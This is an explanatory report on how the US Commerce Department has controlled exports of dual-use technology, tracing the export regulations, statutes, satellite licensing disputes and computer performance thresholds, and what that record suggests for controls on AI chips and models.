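# How the US Commerce Department has controlled exports of dual-use technology, and what that record suggests for software and AI

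## What dual-use export controls are and who runs them

Export controls are government limits on what people and companies may send abroad. Dual-use export controls apply to things with both civilian and military uses, such as a machine tool that can cut parts for cars or missiles, a computer that can model the weather or a warhead, and the software and drawings that go with them. The US Department of Commerce has run these controls under a peacetime statute since 1949. The office in charge is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), called the Bureau of Export Administration (BXA) until 2002. Its rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

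The controls seldom amount to a ban. Most exports do not need a license, which is the government's permission for a particular transaction. According to *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021), a study for Congress's research service, about 96.8% of US exports by value came under the EAR in 2019. Items that need a license for at least some destinations made up 13.7%, and exports that actually required one made up 0.4%, or $6.3 billion.

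The government has applied the same rules to advanced AI chips since October 2022, and since 2025 it has tried to extend them to trained models and to computing power rented over a network. How well the rules fit AI depends a good deal on definitions that officials wrote for machines and drawings.

### What counts as an export

When a Texas company ships a powerful server to a buyer in Brazil, that is an export. If the Brazilian firm later sells the server to a buyer in Chile, that is a reexport, and US rules still apply even though neither party is American. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country, such as when the server passes to another firm in Brazil, or when the same firm stops forecasting weather with it and starts designing rockets. These definitions come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the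 EAR.

The same rules apply to the server's design file. Emailing it to Brazil is an export, because a transmission counts as much as a shipment. Showing it on a screen in Texas to an engineer who is an Indian citizen is also an export, to India. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Talking to the engineer about the design, or letting them see equipment that reveals how it works, can also be a deemed export. The concept covers "technology" (roughly, the information someone needs to develop, make or use an item) and source code, the form of a program that people write and read, but not object code, the compiled form that a computer runs. The Texas company can therefore let the engineer run a controlled program without making a deemed export, but letting them read its source code would be one.

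A deemed export counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If the Indian engineer has since become a permanent resident of Canada, the export is to Canada. The Commerce Department's inspector general objected that people from restricted countries could escape scrutiny by first settling somewhere else, and recommended using country of birth instead. BIS rejected the recommendation in December 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Export Administration Act*.

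All of these definitions require something to be transferred, or at least put to a different use. A customer abroad who only sends jobs to a server in Texas receives neither the machine nor its design, so none of the definitions easily covers this arrangement.

The EAR cover everything located in the United States and every US-origin item wherever it is. They also cover foreign-made goods when controlled US content exceeds 25% of the value for most destinations, or 10% for Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria. For some sensitive items, any amount of controlled US content is enough. The foreign direct product rule extends the EAR to certain goods made abroad with US technology or software, or in a plant that is itself the product of US technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security does not apply the EAR to published information, the results of fundamental research or ordinary university teaching.

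### From the list to the license

An item that is "subject to the EAR" may or may not need a license, depending on what it is, where it is going, who will get it and what they will do with it.

The Commerce Control List, which had about 500 entries in 2010, covers the first of these. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 738* explains how to read one. A sufficiently powerful server, for example, falls under 4A003. The 4 means computers, one of ten categories that run from nuclear materials (0) to aerospace (9). The A means equipment, while B means test and production gear, C materials, D software and E technology. The next digit gives the main reason for control, such as 0 for national security or 1 for missile technology. The server's design file has a separate number, 4E001. Most entries follow lists that the United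 States has agreed with other governments, but a 99 after the letter, as in 4A994 for less powerful computers, marks a control that the United States imposes alone.

Whether a reason for control triggers a license requirement depends on the destination. The Commerce Country Chart lists countries down the side and reasons for control across the top, and an X means that a license requirement applies. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 738—Commerce Country Chart*, Afghanistan has an X in 12 of the 16 columns and Albania has one in nine.

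BIS gives the example of an exporter who wants to send a $10,000 item to Chad under an invented entry, 2A000. The entry controls the item for national security and anti-terrorism reasons. Chad has an X in the relevant national security column but not in the anti-terrorism column. One X is enough to require a license unless a license exception applies.

A license exception is a standing permission to export without an application if certain conditions hold. The invented entry offers two. One is limited to shipments worth up to $5,000, so it doesn't apply here. The other covers shipments to countries in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) Country Group B, which includes Chad. If the remaining conditions hold, the exporter can ship the item. The government doesn't check beforehand whether they do. Under BIS's *Part 740*, an exporter who uses an exception certifies by doing so that the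 shipment qualifies. BIS can withdraw any exception without notice, and it can order a shipment already on its way to turn back or unload at any port of call.

Country groups mostly determine which exceptions can lift a license requirement shown on the Country Chart. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups* lists close partners and members of international control arrangements in Group A. Group B is very broad. Group D covers countries that raise particular concerns, with separate columns for national security, nuclear, chemical and biological, and missile risks and for US arms embargoes. Russia is in all five columns and China in four. Group E contains Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria. A country can be in several groups at once.

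Changing a country's group can change which license exceptions exporters may use, as the United Arab Emirates shows. In 2006 reports emerged that computer circuits sold to the UAE had gone on to Iran and ended up in bomb detonators in Iraq. The next year BIS proposed a new Group C for countries where goods were likely to be diverted, with the UAE as the obvious candidate. It never finished the rule, and Group C is still empty. In July 2026 the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) instead took the country out of the missile and chemical-biological columns of Group D and put it in A:5, a column of favored partners. US firms can now use the exception for temporary exports to display a drone controlled for missile-technology reasons at an Emirati trade show, though the drone's underlying license requirement did not change. BIS expected the rule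 to reduce license applications by about 50 a year. It kept its license requirement for advanced AI chips except where the recipients are the UAE government or companies that BIS has approved by name.

Items that are subject to the EAR but match no entry on the list are called EAR99. They include most consumer goods and can usually be exported without a license, but the buyer and the use still matter. BIS can refuse a license for an unlisted item bound for a weapons program or a military end use. It also publishes an Entity List of foreign companies, institutions and people, which named 1,644 of them in fiscal year 2020. Exporting any item subject to the EAR to most of those listed requires a license.

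### Commerce, State and Treasury

Commerce shares responsibility for export controls with two other departments. The State Department licenses weapons and other military items, which it lists on the US Munitions List under the Arms Export Control Act. Its rules are much stricter. Nearly every item on the list needs a license for nearly every destination, and a company that makes one must register and pay a yearly fee even if it never exports anything. State also has no 25% allowance, so a foreign product that contains even one munitions-list component, whatever its value, stays under State's control. Companies therefore care a great deal about which list their product is on. Commerce controls some military items too, because the Obama administration moved many less sensitive military parts to its list from 2013 onward.

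The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control runs sanctions. It mainly regulates transactions and the parties to them, and it administers comprehensive embargoes on Cuba and Iran. An exporter may have to meet both Treasury and Commerce requirements for the same sale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Department of Energy also have licensing powers over nuclear exports.

The departments' lists depend on one another, but updates sometimes lag. The arms-embargo column of Commerce's Country Group D copies a State Department list. State removed Cambodia from that list on November 7, 2025, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) didn't make the matching change until February 3, 2026. When the two differ, State's version prevails.

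Commerce's role in controlling American exports is awkward because the department also promotes them. Until 1985, its International Trade Administration did both jobs. The Reagan administration then moved licensing and enforcement into a separate office, still within Commerce.

### The statutes from 1940 to 2018

The modern system began as a war measure. On July 2, 1940, Congress allowed the president to prohibit or curtail exports of military equipment, and of the machinery, tools and materials for making it, in the interest of national defense. Roosevelt (1940) used the power the same day in *Proclamation No. 2413, Signed by President Roosevelt, July 2, 1940*. In September, the White House (1940) announced that plans, specifications and "technical information of any kind" on the design of aircraft and their engines would need an export license. Congress widened the president's power in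 1942 to cover any articles or technical data.

After the war Congress kept renewing this authority for short periods, now mostly for economic reasons. Europe and East Asia were in ruins, American goods were scarce, and unlimited foreign demand would have pushed up prices at home. The last renewal ran to February 28, 1949, according to a note in Justia's *1994 US Code* (1994). The Export Control Act of 1949 became law two days before the renewal expired.

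Congress (1949) gave three purposes for the controls. The first was still to protect the domestic economy from "the excessive drain of scarce materials". The others were to further US foreign policy and to watch over exports that mattered to national security. With the Cold War under way, national security soon became the dominant purpose. *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* (Wallerstein and Snyder) identifies two features of the 1949 Act that survived every later revision: the executive branch has wide freedom to decide what needs a license, and its rulemaking is largely exempt from public comment and court review. Also in 1949, the United States and its allies set up a committee, CoCom, to coordinate their embargoes on the Soviet bloc.

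Congress renewed the 1949 Act with little change until 1965. By the end of that decade, trade mattered more to the economy, and American firms complained that European and Japanese competitors were selling goods that they could not. The Export Administration Act of 1969 replaced a near-embargo with an attempt to balance control and trade, a change reflected in the use of "administration" instead of "control" in its name. It also introduced the idea of foreign availability. If buyers can get enough of a comparable item elsewhere, a US control fails to keep it from them, and American sellers lose the business. The president could still control such items but had to give Congress the reasons.

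Congress rewrote the law in 1979, and today's EAR descend from that version. The new law drew on the Bucy report, a 1976 Defense Department advisory report that recommended focusing controls less on finished products and more on know-how, key equipment and complete factories.

### What a lapse cost

All these laws had expiry dates, and Congress repeatedly failed to renew them in time. According to a file in the Ford Library, the 1969 Act, as extended, expired on September 30, 1974, before its renewal was ready. The president kept the controls in force under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. The same thing happened in 1976. From 1977 the substitute was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which presidents invoked for this purpose in 1983, 1984, 1990, 1994 and 2001. The system ran on emergency powers from 1994 to 2018, except for about ten months in 2000–2001 when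 the lapsed law was revived.

IEEPA requires the president to declare a national emergency. George H. W. Bush declared one in 1990, citing the expiry of the export control law as the "unusual and extraordinary threat."

Licensing continued when the 1979 Act lapsed, and BIS's predecessor even published a complete reorganization of the EAR during a lapse in 1996. But the Congressional Research Service described in 2010 how lapses had harmed enforcement and legal certainty. Commerce's enforcement agents lost their police powers and had to obtain status as special deputy US marshals, which took time and money. The Act had exempted most licensing decisions from court review, and a president could not restore that exemption by executive order. IEEPA also did not explicitly protect the confidentiality of license applications, which contain much that companies would not want competitors to read.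 The lapse was also somewhat embarrassing, since the US government was urging Russia, China and others to strengthen their export control laws while its own had expired.

Penalties were the most measurable loss.

| Law in force | Maximum criminal fine for an individual | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 Act | $250,000 | $10,000, or $100,000 in national security cases |
| IEEPA before October 2007 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
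| IEEPA from October 2007 | $1 million | $250,000 |
| Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | $1 million | $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater |

A $50,000 penalty was hardly a deterrent to a company shipping equipment worth millions. Congress fixed much of this in 2007 by raising the IEEPA penalties. After that, individuals faced heavier fines under IEEPA than the 1979 Act would have allowed. A company could still face a smaller fine than under the 1979 Act, which had set the criminal fine for firms at up to $1 million or five times the value of the exports. The problems with police powers, court review and confidentiality remained.

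The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which became law on August 13, 2018, has no expiry date. It kept the existing EAR in force, strengthened the law-enforcement powers of Commerce's agents and required the government to look for emerging technologies that need control. Fergusson and colleagues point out that it was the first US export control statute to treat economic security explicitly as part of national security. ECRA covers some activities as well as items. Americans anywhere in the world can need permission to support foreign missile, nuclear, chemical or biological weapons work, or foreign military intelligence services, even when they send nothing abroad.

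## Deciding what to control and which department should hold it

These laws leave it to officials to decide which machines and materials need a license. Since the 1970s, Congress has told them to weigh how much know-how an export carries, whether foreign firms sell the same thing and, most recently, how new the technology is. Officials also have to decide whether an item belongs on Commerce's list or State's, and for commercial satellites that choice mattered at least as much as any of these factors.

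### The Bucy report

In 1976 a task force of the Defense Science Board, a group of experts who advise the Pentagon, concluded that the government was controlling the wrong exports. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments chaired the task force, whose members came from industry, the Defense and Commerce departments, the White House and the CIA. *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology*, known as the Bucy report, drew on separate studies of airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors, and it influenced the 1979 Act.

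All four study groups found that design and manufacturing know-how was most worth protecting. A country that learns how to make a jet engine, rather than just buying one, can make hundreds and then design a better one, and nobody can take the knowledge back.

The task force ranked 17 ways of passing technology abroad by how much the recipient learns. Turnkey factories, which a supplier builds and hands over ready to run, came first, followed by licenses with extensive teaching, and trade exhibits came last. Selling a product without maintenance and operating data also ranked near the bottom, because the task force thought engineers could rarely work out how to manufacture a product by taking it apart. The members admitted the ranking was somewhat arbitrary, though the four study groups had agreed closely on it.

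Bucy's group wanted the government to concentrate on detailed instruction in designing and making things, on "keystone" equipment, and on products that came with sophisticated help in operating or maintaining them. A keystone machine is the one specialized tool that completes a production line otherwise built from general-purpose equipment. For any other product, the group wanted officials to ask what it would enable a user to do, and expected most sales to be approved quickly. It accepted that some undesirable technology would be exported as a result, because officials could then look more closely at the few dangerous deals. The licensing office was receiving more than 200 applications a day and seemed to give a routine sale as much attention as a factory contract.

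The task force put little trust in buyers' promises. Companies that sold large computers to communist countries had to keep staff on site and account for the computers' use every month. Sellers were therefore responsible for reporting their own customers, and the task force thought few would do so rigorously. Promises were even less useful for protecting know-how, because an engineer who has learned a process for civilian work can apply it to weapons.

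Bucy's group also thought the value of a control depends on how the technology is advancing. If two countries are improving the same technology in small steps, the one behind will eventually catch up, and a control only delays this. If the leader has made a conceptual jump, few people know how it works and secrecy is easier to keep. The group would have refused to export the key elements of such a jump to almost anyone, while allowing the export of many smaller improvements. It is hard to tell the two apart at the time, and the group offered little advice on how to do so beyond asking people who work in the field.

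### What became of the critical-technologies list

The 1979 Act ordered the Defense Department to turn Bucy's categories into a list. Defense first issued the Militarily Critical Technologies List in 1980 and kept it secret for four years. Halloran (1984), in *U.S. Lists Technology Export Curbs*, reported that the published list had 20 categories of know-how and included artificial intelligence among its specific items. The list also covered technical documents that might accompany a permitted export, because the Pentagon believed a buyer could derive restricted know-how from them by analysis or reverse engineering. That reasoning fits poorly with the task force's low opinion of reverse engineering.

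The critical-technologies list was supposed to feed into Commerce's own control list. But Commerce found it too broad to settle individual cases and was already complaining about this in 1982, according to *Protecting Defense Technologies* (2013), a study by GAO, Congress's audit office. The list also did little to loosen controls on items that no longer mattered. Around 1990 the contractor that compiled it compared it with 115 categories on CoCom's industrial list and recommended loosening controls in 60% of them and deleting another 10%, according to the National Academies' *The U.S. and Multilateral Export Control Regimes* (1991). But when an item came off the critical-technologies list, the government did not necessarily take it off the export control lists.

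By 2013 the list had more than 500 datasheets and nobody was maintaining them. Defense had cut the program's budget from $4 million to about $1.5 million, stopped updates in 2011 and taken the public version off the internet. Commerce and State officials told GAO that the loss had not impeded their work. The Pentagon office that reviews license applications relied on its own 50 engineers and their contacts, who knew more about fast-moving technologies than a printed reference could contain. An official from the list's own program reasonably objected that this informal method left no record and didn't guarantee consistent criteria, though that objection didn't make the list more useful to licensing officers.

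Defense started a successor, the Critical Programs and Technologies List, in 2016. In January 2021 the department still had not decided how to share the latest version with other agencies, according to GAO's *DOD Critical Technologies*. Bucy's basic distinction has lasted better than the list. Commerce's entries still use separate letters for production equipment and technology.

### Foreign availability

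In 1977 Congress strengthened the foreign availability rule of 1969. It told the president not to control goods that the Soviet bloc could freely get from other countries, unless national security required the controls. Commerce set up a small unit in 1983 to identify those goods. GAO's *Export Controls* (1988) describes how the unit worked.

A company, a trade association, an industry advisory committee or Commerce itself could start an assessment. The staff then had to show four things about the foreign product:

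- its quality was comparable to that of the American one;
- at least one Soviet-bloc country could actually obtain it;
- it was not of US origin;
- there was enough of it to meet the bloc's military needs.

They collected brochures, visited trade fairs and foreign factories, and asked the intelligence agencies. They sent their draft to the Defense Department for comment, and a Commerce under secretary made the decision. If the finding was positive, Commerce dropped the license requirement for non-communist destinations. Dropping it for the Soviet bloc also required CoCom's agreement. The president could overrule a positive finding, but then had to negotiate with the foreign government to cut off the supply. If 18 months of talks failed, Commerce had to drop the license requirement.

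The first item to complete the process was the automatic wafer saw, which cuts a disc of silicon into chips. Commerce published its finding in July 1986 and lifted the control on sales to the Soviet bloc in March 1987. Commerce and Defense took two of those eight months to agree on the cables to the US delegation at CoCom.

Few items followed. In 1988 Congress imposed deadlines, after which the process sped up somewhat, as figures from GAO and the National Academies show.

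| | Through July 1987 | From the 1988 trade act to late 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed assessments | 9 | 14 |
| Findings of foreign availability | 2 | 10 |
| Decontrols that followed | 2 | 5 |
| Average time | 16 months per assessment | More than 7 months from claim to decontrol |

Under the law and regulations of the earlier period, an assessment was expected to take 90 days. Another 26 assessments were still open in July 1987, one of them after 47 months.

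Much of the delay came from disagreement with the Defense Department. The law required Commerce only to consult Defense, but GAO found that Commerce was reluctant to publish a finding over Defense's objections. Commerce's staff said Defense often disputed positive findings and had never opposed a negative one. The departments also disagreed about how to share evidence. Commerce invited Defense to read the files at its offices, but Defense said it lacked the staff to do so and wanted copies.

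The criteria left a lot of room for disagreement. The National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991) called the procedure "seriously flawed" and said that nobody had workable definitions of terms such as "sufficient quantity." In 1989, Commerce and Defense argued over whether to allow exports of personal computers to the Soviet Union. To apply the quantity test, they had to estimate how many PCs the Warsaw Pact's armies needed. Neither department could know that, so each was free to choose an estimate that suited it.

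Even a president's approval did not always end a control. Commerce began assessing wire bonders, machines that attach fine wires to chips, in 1985. Two years later it recommended decontrol, and the president approved. But in 1988 the government opened talks with the country that made the competing machines, hoping it would control them too. That country refused, arguing that wire bonders were not strategically critical and that the Soviet Union and East Germany already had them. A dispute among US agencies was still holding up decontrol in 1990, according to the National Academies.

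Political pressure removed controls much faster than the assessments, which had freed a handful of products in seven years. In June 1990, a few months after communist governments fell in Eastern Europe, CoCom's members dropped 30 of their 116 control categories and parts of 13 others. The White House had made clear that it wanted broad decontrol and kept pressing the agencies until they agreed. The assessments could supply evidence, but they gave no department a reason to give up a control it wanted to keep.

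The computer experts proposed replacing some of this argument with a test that treated a computer product as too common to control if it met six of eight conditions. These included cumulative production of at least a million units, a price below $25,000, manufacturers in at least two countries outside CoCom, and a volume of less than a cubic meter. A PC built around Intel's 80286 chip easily passed. The test required no estimate of Soviet military demand, although someone still had to choose the numbers. That a machine could still be kept from foreign buyers later became one of the three premises for computer controls.

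### Emerging and foundational technologies

A foreign availability assessment starts with a product that is already controlled and has foreign competitors. Congress tried to act earlier with ECRA, which, according to Fergusson and colleagues, requires an interagency process for setting new controls on "emerging and foundational technologies." The law doesn't define "emerging" or "foundational," but a technology qualifies if it is essential to US national security and existing controls don't cover it.

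Commerce, Defense, State and Energy take part in identifying technologies to control. They have to consider how far a technology has developed abroad, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would do much to stop its spread. They can draw on classified information, and they must give the public a chance to comment. Once the agencies have identified a technology, Commerce has to require a license at least for countries under a US embargo, including China, which is under an arms embargo. The State Department then has to propose the same control to the relevant international groups. Identifying a technology also brings foreign investment in companies that work on it within the scope of national security review.

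These criteria move the foreign availability question to the start of the process. That makes sense, since the earlier system had so much trouble removing a control once it existed. But officials must now predict the military importance of something that may not yet have a product, a market or an obvious use.

BIS began by publishing a notice on November 19, 2018, that asked for criteria for identifying these technologies but contained no draft rule. Atherton (2018) observed in *To maintain tech edge, US seeks export controls on AI* that the notice brought AI into the world of export controls. AI and machine learning were one of its 14 candidate categories, which also included biotechnology, quantum computing, robotics and hypersonics. The examples under AI included neural networks, computer vision, speech processing and natural language processing, which together cover most of the field.

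BIS received more than 200 comments. Universities, companies and trade associations generally warned that the categories were far too broad. A control on "computer vision", for example, could cover missile seekers, phone cameras and students' homework. Many pointed out that researchers publish their AI methods and developers everywhere share the code, so a US control would mostly handicap Americans. Universities worried about foreign students and the exemption for fundamental research. Companies asked BIS to define items narrowly and act with allies, because a US-only control would encourage firms to move their research elsewhere. Supporters of controls also had doubts. The analyst Elsa Kania told Atherton that controls might slow China's progress but would not remove the long-term challenge, and that the United States also needed to invest in its own research.

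The controls that followed were few and narrow. In January 2020 BIS controlled one kind of AI software, used to train neural networks to pick out objects in satellite and aerial images, but under an older procedure for temporary controls. That October it added controls on six emerging technologies, including certain software for making advanced chips and tools for extracting data from locked devices. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of about 40 countries that succeeded CoCom, had already agreed to control all six. In August 2022 BIS added four more, including two materials for high-power electronics and software for designing a new type of transistor. By then it had also given up distinguishing "emerging" technologies from "foundational" ones.

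Some members of Congress saw this as a failure to carry out the law. BIS had reason to be cautious, though. It could write a precise entry for a material or a particular design program that allies would accept, but nobody had found a comparable entry for machine learning in general. Chips were an easier target for the October 2022 controls because their performance can be measured and they come from a small number of factories. The emerging-technology clause drew attention again in June 2026 with an order on two Anthropic models.

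### Commerce or State

Once the government decides to control an item, it must decide which department will control it. Under the rules in force in 1991, the State Department could put an item on the Munitions List if it was "inherently military in character" or had mainly military uses. Neither a civilian use nor an exporter's plan to sell the item to civilians took it off the list. The National Academies found metal fasteners and air conditioning units on the list. An exporter who was unsure could ask for a ruling, but the State Department made it, and Commerce did not have an equal say.

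According to GAO's *Export Controls*, a 1993 study of items proposed for transfer, Commerce argued for reversing the burden of proof, so that dual-use items would go on its own list unless State and Defense could show that moving them would jeopardize national security. The two departments agreed to give up more than two dozen commodities, including some vessels and explosives, but kept several others.

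For an exporter, the most visible difference was license processing time. In 1989 State took an average of 49 business days and Commerce took 17. The gap overstates Commerce's speed advantage, because Commerce handled many easy cases alone. When it had to consult other agencies, it averaged 67 days. State also reorganized its licensing office in 1990 and cut its average to 13 days in a two-month sample that spring. Other differences lasted longer. State still had no 25% allowance for American parts, and a large sale of items on the Munitions List could require notice to Congress.

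### Satellites

Licensing of communications satellites moved in both directions between State and Commerce. State originally licensed them all. In 1992 the first Bush administration began transferring those without particularly sensitive military features to Commerce, and in 1996 the Clinton administration transferred the rest. It also transferred most encryption software at the end of that year. Satellite makers had pressed for the satellite transfers because they were selling to telephone and television companies, many of which wanted to launch on cheap Chinese rockets.

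In January 1995 one of those rockets exploded while carrying a satellite built by Hughes. In February 1996 another crashed into a hillside seconds after takeoff, destroying a satellite built by Space Systems/Loral. Insurers wanted to know what had gone wrong before they would cover further launches. Hughes investigated the first accident and shared its findings with the Chinese after a Commerce official approved the release. Loral led a review of the second, with Hughes engineers taking part, and sent the report to China without a license.

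Satellite launchers and long-range missiles have much in common, so advice on why a rocket's guidance failed can help make both more reliable. Pentagon analysts concluded that Loral and Hughes had harmed national security, and a House committee under Christopher Cox later reached a similar view. The companies disputed how much the Chinese had learned. Loral settled with the government for $20 million in 2002, and Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled for $32 million in 2003.

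In October 1998, before the settlements, Congress ordered commercial satellites and their parts back onto the Munitions List, and State took over licensing them on March 15, 1999. Satellites were the only item whose department was set by statute, so the president could not move them again without a new law. Manufacturers now needed State's approval for many technical discussions with foreign customers and insurers, including those in allied countries. They also had to pay for the Defense Department monitors required at launches abroad.

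The effect of the 1999 change on the industry is disputed. Manufacturers often quoted an estimate that the US share of the world satellite market fell from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005. Those figures cannot isolate the effect of the change because they start four years before it. The telecommunications bust after 2000 also cut demand, and European manufacturers were improving anyway. Customers order only a few dozen large commercial satellites a year, so a handful of contracts can change the share considerably.

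There is better evidence that the rules drove some buyers away, though it doesn't show how many. The European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space designed a satellite without controlled American parts and advertised it that way. Chinese rockets began launching these satellites in 2007. American suppliers lost business because of the control, and the satellites still flew on Chinese rockets, although the control may have limited what China learned from American engineers.

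In 2012 the Defense and State departments told Congress that most communications satellites could safely return to Commerce's control. To support that assessment, Defense updated the space section of its critical-technologies list, the only section it updated that year, according to GAO. In January 2013 Congress gave the president back the power to choose which department controlled satellite exports, but kept a ban on exports to China. Commerce took over most commercial satellites and many of their parts in 2014. Spacecraft with sensitive military or intelligence capabilities stayed with State.

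The return mainly helped companies that trade with allies. They could use a license exception for many shipments to close partners, and foreign manufacturers regained the 25% allowance for American parts, except in satellites bound for countries under a US arms embargo. State kept control of the activity that had caused the scandal. Helping a foreign company fit a satellite to its rocket, or investigate a failed launch, still requires State's permission, even when the satellite itself is on Commerce's list.

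## Setting and revising a performance threshold for computers and chips

Computer makers fought over where to set the performance threshold for export controls, whereas satellite makers fought over which department would license their products. Weapons laboratories use computers, but so does almost everyone else, so Commerce can't sensibly require a license for every machine. Instead, it sets a level of performance and controls exports of computers above it. Computers keep getting faster, so the level has to keep changing. By GAO's count, presidents changed it seven times between 1993 and January 2002.

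Until the mid-1980s the United States had no numerical threshold and controlled nearly every computer bound for a communist country. Then manufacturers around the world began making millions of personal computers, too many to track. Commerce lifted controls on the first models, including IBM's PC-XT, in January 1985. For the most powerful machines, the United States made an arrangement in 1984 with Japan, the other main producer, under which the two governments kept a list of about ten supercomputers and coordinated their sale. In 1991 they replaced the list with a threshold of 195 MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second.

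Engineers calculate a computer's MTOPS from its design, without running it. They multiply the greatest number of operations it could perform each second by 1/3 + L/96, where L is the length in bits of the numbers it works with. A 64-bit operation therefore counts in full, and a 32-bit operation as two-thirds.

The 195 MTOPS threshold was soon out of date. When Bill Clinton visited the computer maker Silicon Graphics in February 1993, an employee challenged him to raise it, because the company's desktop workstations now counted as supercomputers. The administration wanted 2,000 MTOPS, but its talks with Japan produced only 1,500, which took effect in February 1994. A year later, the administration was reviewing the threshold again.

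### Three premises and two bounds

For that review, Commerce and Defense commissioned a study from Stanford University. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, argued that a computer threshold makes sense only if three premises hold:

1. Some problems of great importance to national security need high-performance computers, and lesser machines solve them badly or not at all.
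2. Countries of concern have the scientific and military ability to work on such problems.
3. The computers have features that make it possible to control them.

If either of the first two fails, there is no reason for the control. If the third fails, the control doesn't work.

Goodman and colleagues turned these premises into a range of acceptable thresholds. The lower bound is the performance below which governments can no longer keep computers from a determined buyer. They estimated it from factors such as a machine's size, the number sold, the number of dealers handling it and how easily a user could add processors. They thought governments lost control of a model about two years after its launch, because by then the first owners are replacing it and the maker may not know where the old machines go. In mid-1995 they put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They expected it to reach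 about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

The upper bound is the performance required by the least demanding important military application that uncontrollable machines cannot yet run. A higher threshold would allow uncontrolled exports of computers that can run it. The study found a group of research and development applications starting at about 7,000 MTOPS and a group of military operations at about 10,000, including detailed weather forecasting and defense against anti-ship missiles. In 1995, officials could therefore defend any threshold between roughly 5,000 and 7,000, and a cautious official would choose the lower end.

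The study forecast that the lower bound would pass 7,000 by 1997. Once that happens, a control can no longer deny anyone the first group of applications, so they drop out of the calculation and the upper bound rises to the next group, at 10,000. A few years later the lower bound passes that one too. Each time, officials need a more demanding application to justify the threshold. When they run out of applications that matter, the bounds have crossed and no number satisfies all three premises. According to the study, officials would then have to question the control itself. The study suggested that most national security applications could already run on uncontrollable machines, or would before 2000, and called for a fresh review at least every 12 months.

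Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer repeated the exercise in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998). They found hardware controls still viable but much weaker. High-performance computers had many military uses, but it was getting hard to find one that was extremely important, that a country of concern would pursue, and that required a computer the United States could still withhold.

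### The 1996 tiers and the 1997 Act

The Clinton administration used the first study to write new rules, which took effect in January 1996. The rules raised the basic level from 1,500 to 2,000 MTOPS and sorted countries into four tiers.

| Tier | Examples | License required in 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia | None |
| 2 | Latin America, South Korea, Southeast Asia, South Africa | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
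| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel | Above 2,000 for military or weapons-related buyers, above 7,000 for all others |
| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, North Korea | Near-total embargo |

The civilian limit of 7,000 fits the study's range, but the military limit of 2,000 does not, because according to the study everything below 4,000 was already beyond control. Officials could not explain to GAO how they had arrived at the military limit.

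The number of license applications Commerce approved for high-performance computers quickly fell, from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. Exporters now had to decide for themselves whether a buyer in a tier 3 country was civilian, which in China was often hard to tell without intelligence that only the government had. They shipped 77 high-performance computers to China from January 1996 to September 1997, none of them under an individual license. Seventeen American computers also reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally, and in July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 export violations and was fined $8.5 million.

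Congress responded in November 1997 with a section of the annual defense authorization act that required exporters to notify Commerce before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Commerce, Defense, Energy and State then had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the sale needed a license. After delivery, Commerce had to check on every such machine. The president could raise the notification level, but only after sending Congress a report and waiting six months. The report had to cover whether foreign suppliers offered computers at the new level, all the potential military uses of such computers, and what those uses would mean for US security.

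The checks were the weakest part of the controls. An inspector can confirm that a computer is where it should be, but officials at the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that it is easy to conceal what a computer is doing. China allowed no checks until 1998 and then decided when they took place. By January 2002 about 700 checks were outstanding, some for computers that were by then too slow to need controlling.

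### From 7,000 to 190,000 in six years

The thresholds for tier 3 then rose faster and faster.

| Announced | Level above which civilian buyers in tier 3 needed a license (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The 1999 change raised the separate military limit from 2,000 to 6,500. In August 2000 the administration dropped the distinction and applied one limit to all buyers.

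Most new desktop computers sold in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a study for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). Under the 1996 limits, all of these desktops would have needed a license for export to a military buyer in China, and the faster ones would have needed a license for any buyer there. The 2002 threshold was about 16 times the speed of the fastest of these desktops.

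In January 2001 Clinton said he favored ending the computer controls because there was no meaningful standard for them, but the 1997 Act prevented him from doing so. In May 2003 the House rejected, by 217 votes to 207, an attempt to repeal the Act's computer provisions.

### What GAO objected to

Congress's auditors accepted that computers were improving quickly, but they complained that the government kept raising the threshold without doing the analysis needed to justify it.

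GAO found that the Stanford study offered little evidence for calling computers uncontrollable. The study suggested that tracking becomes difficult somewhere between 200 units and several thousand, but it never estimated what tracking would cost. The government had also asked for an assessment of what countries of concern could do with the machines, which bears on the second premise, but the study described only American uses. Its principal author replied that the government didn't collect such data systematically. The 1998 study added that its authors had asked the security agencies which countries could use these computers for which purposes and had received few answers.

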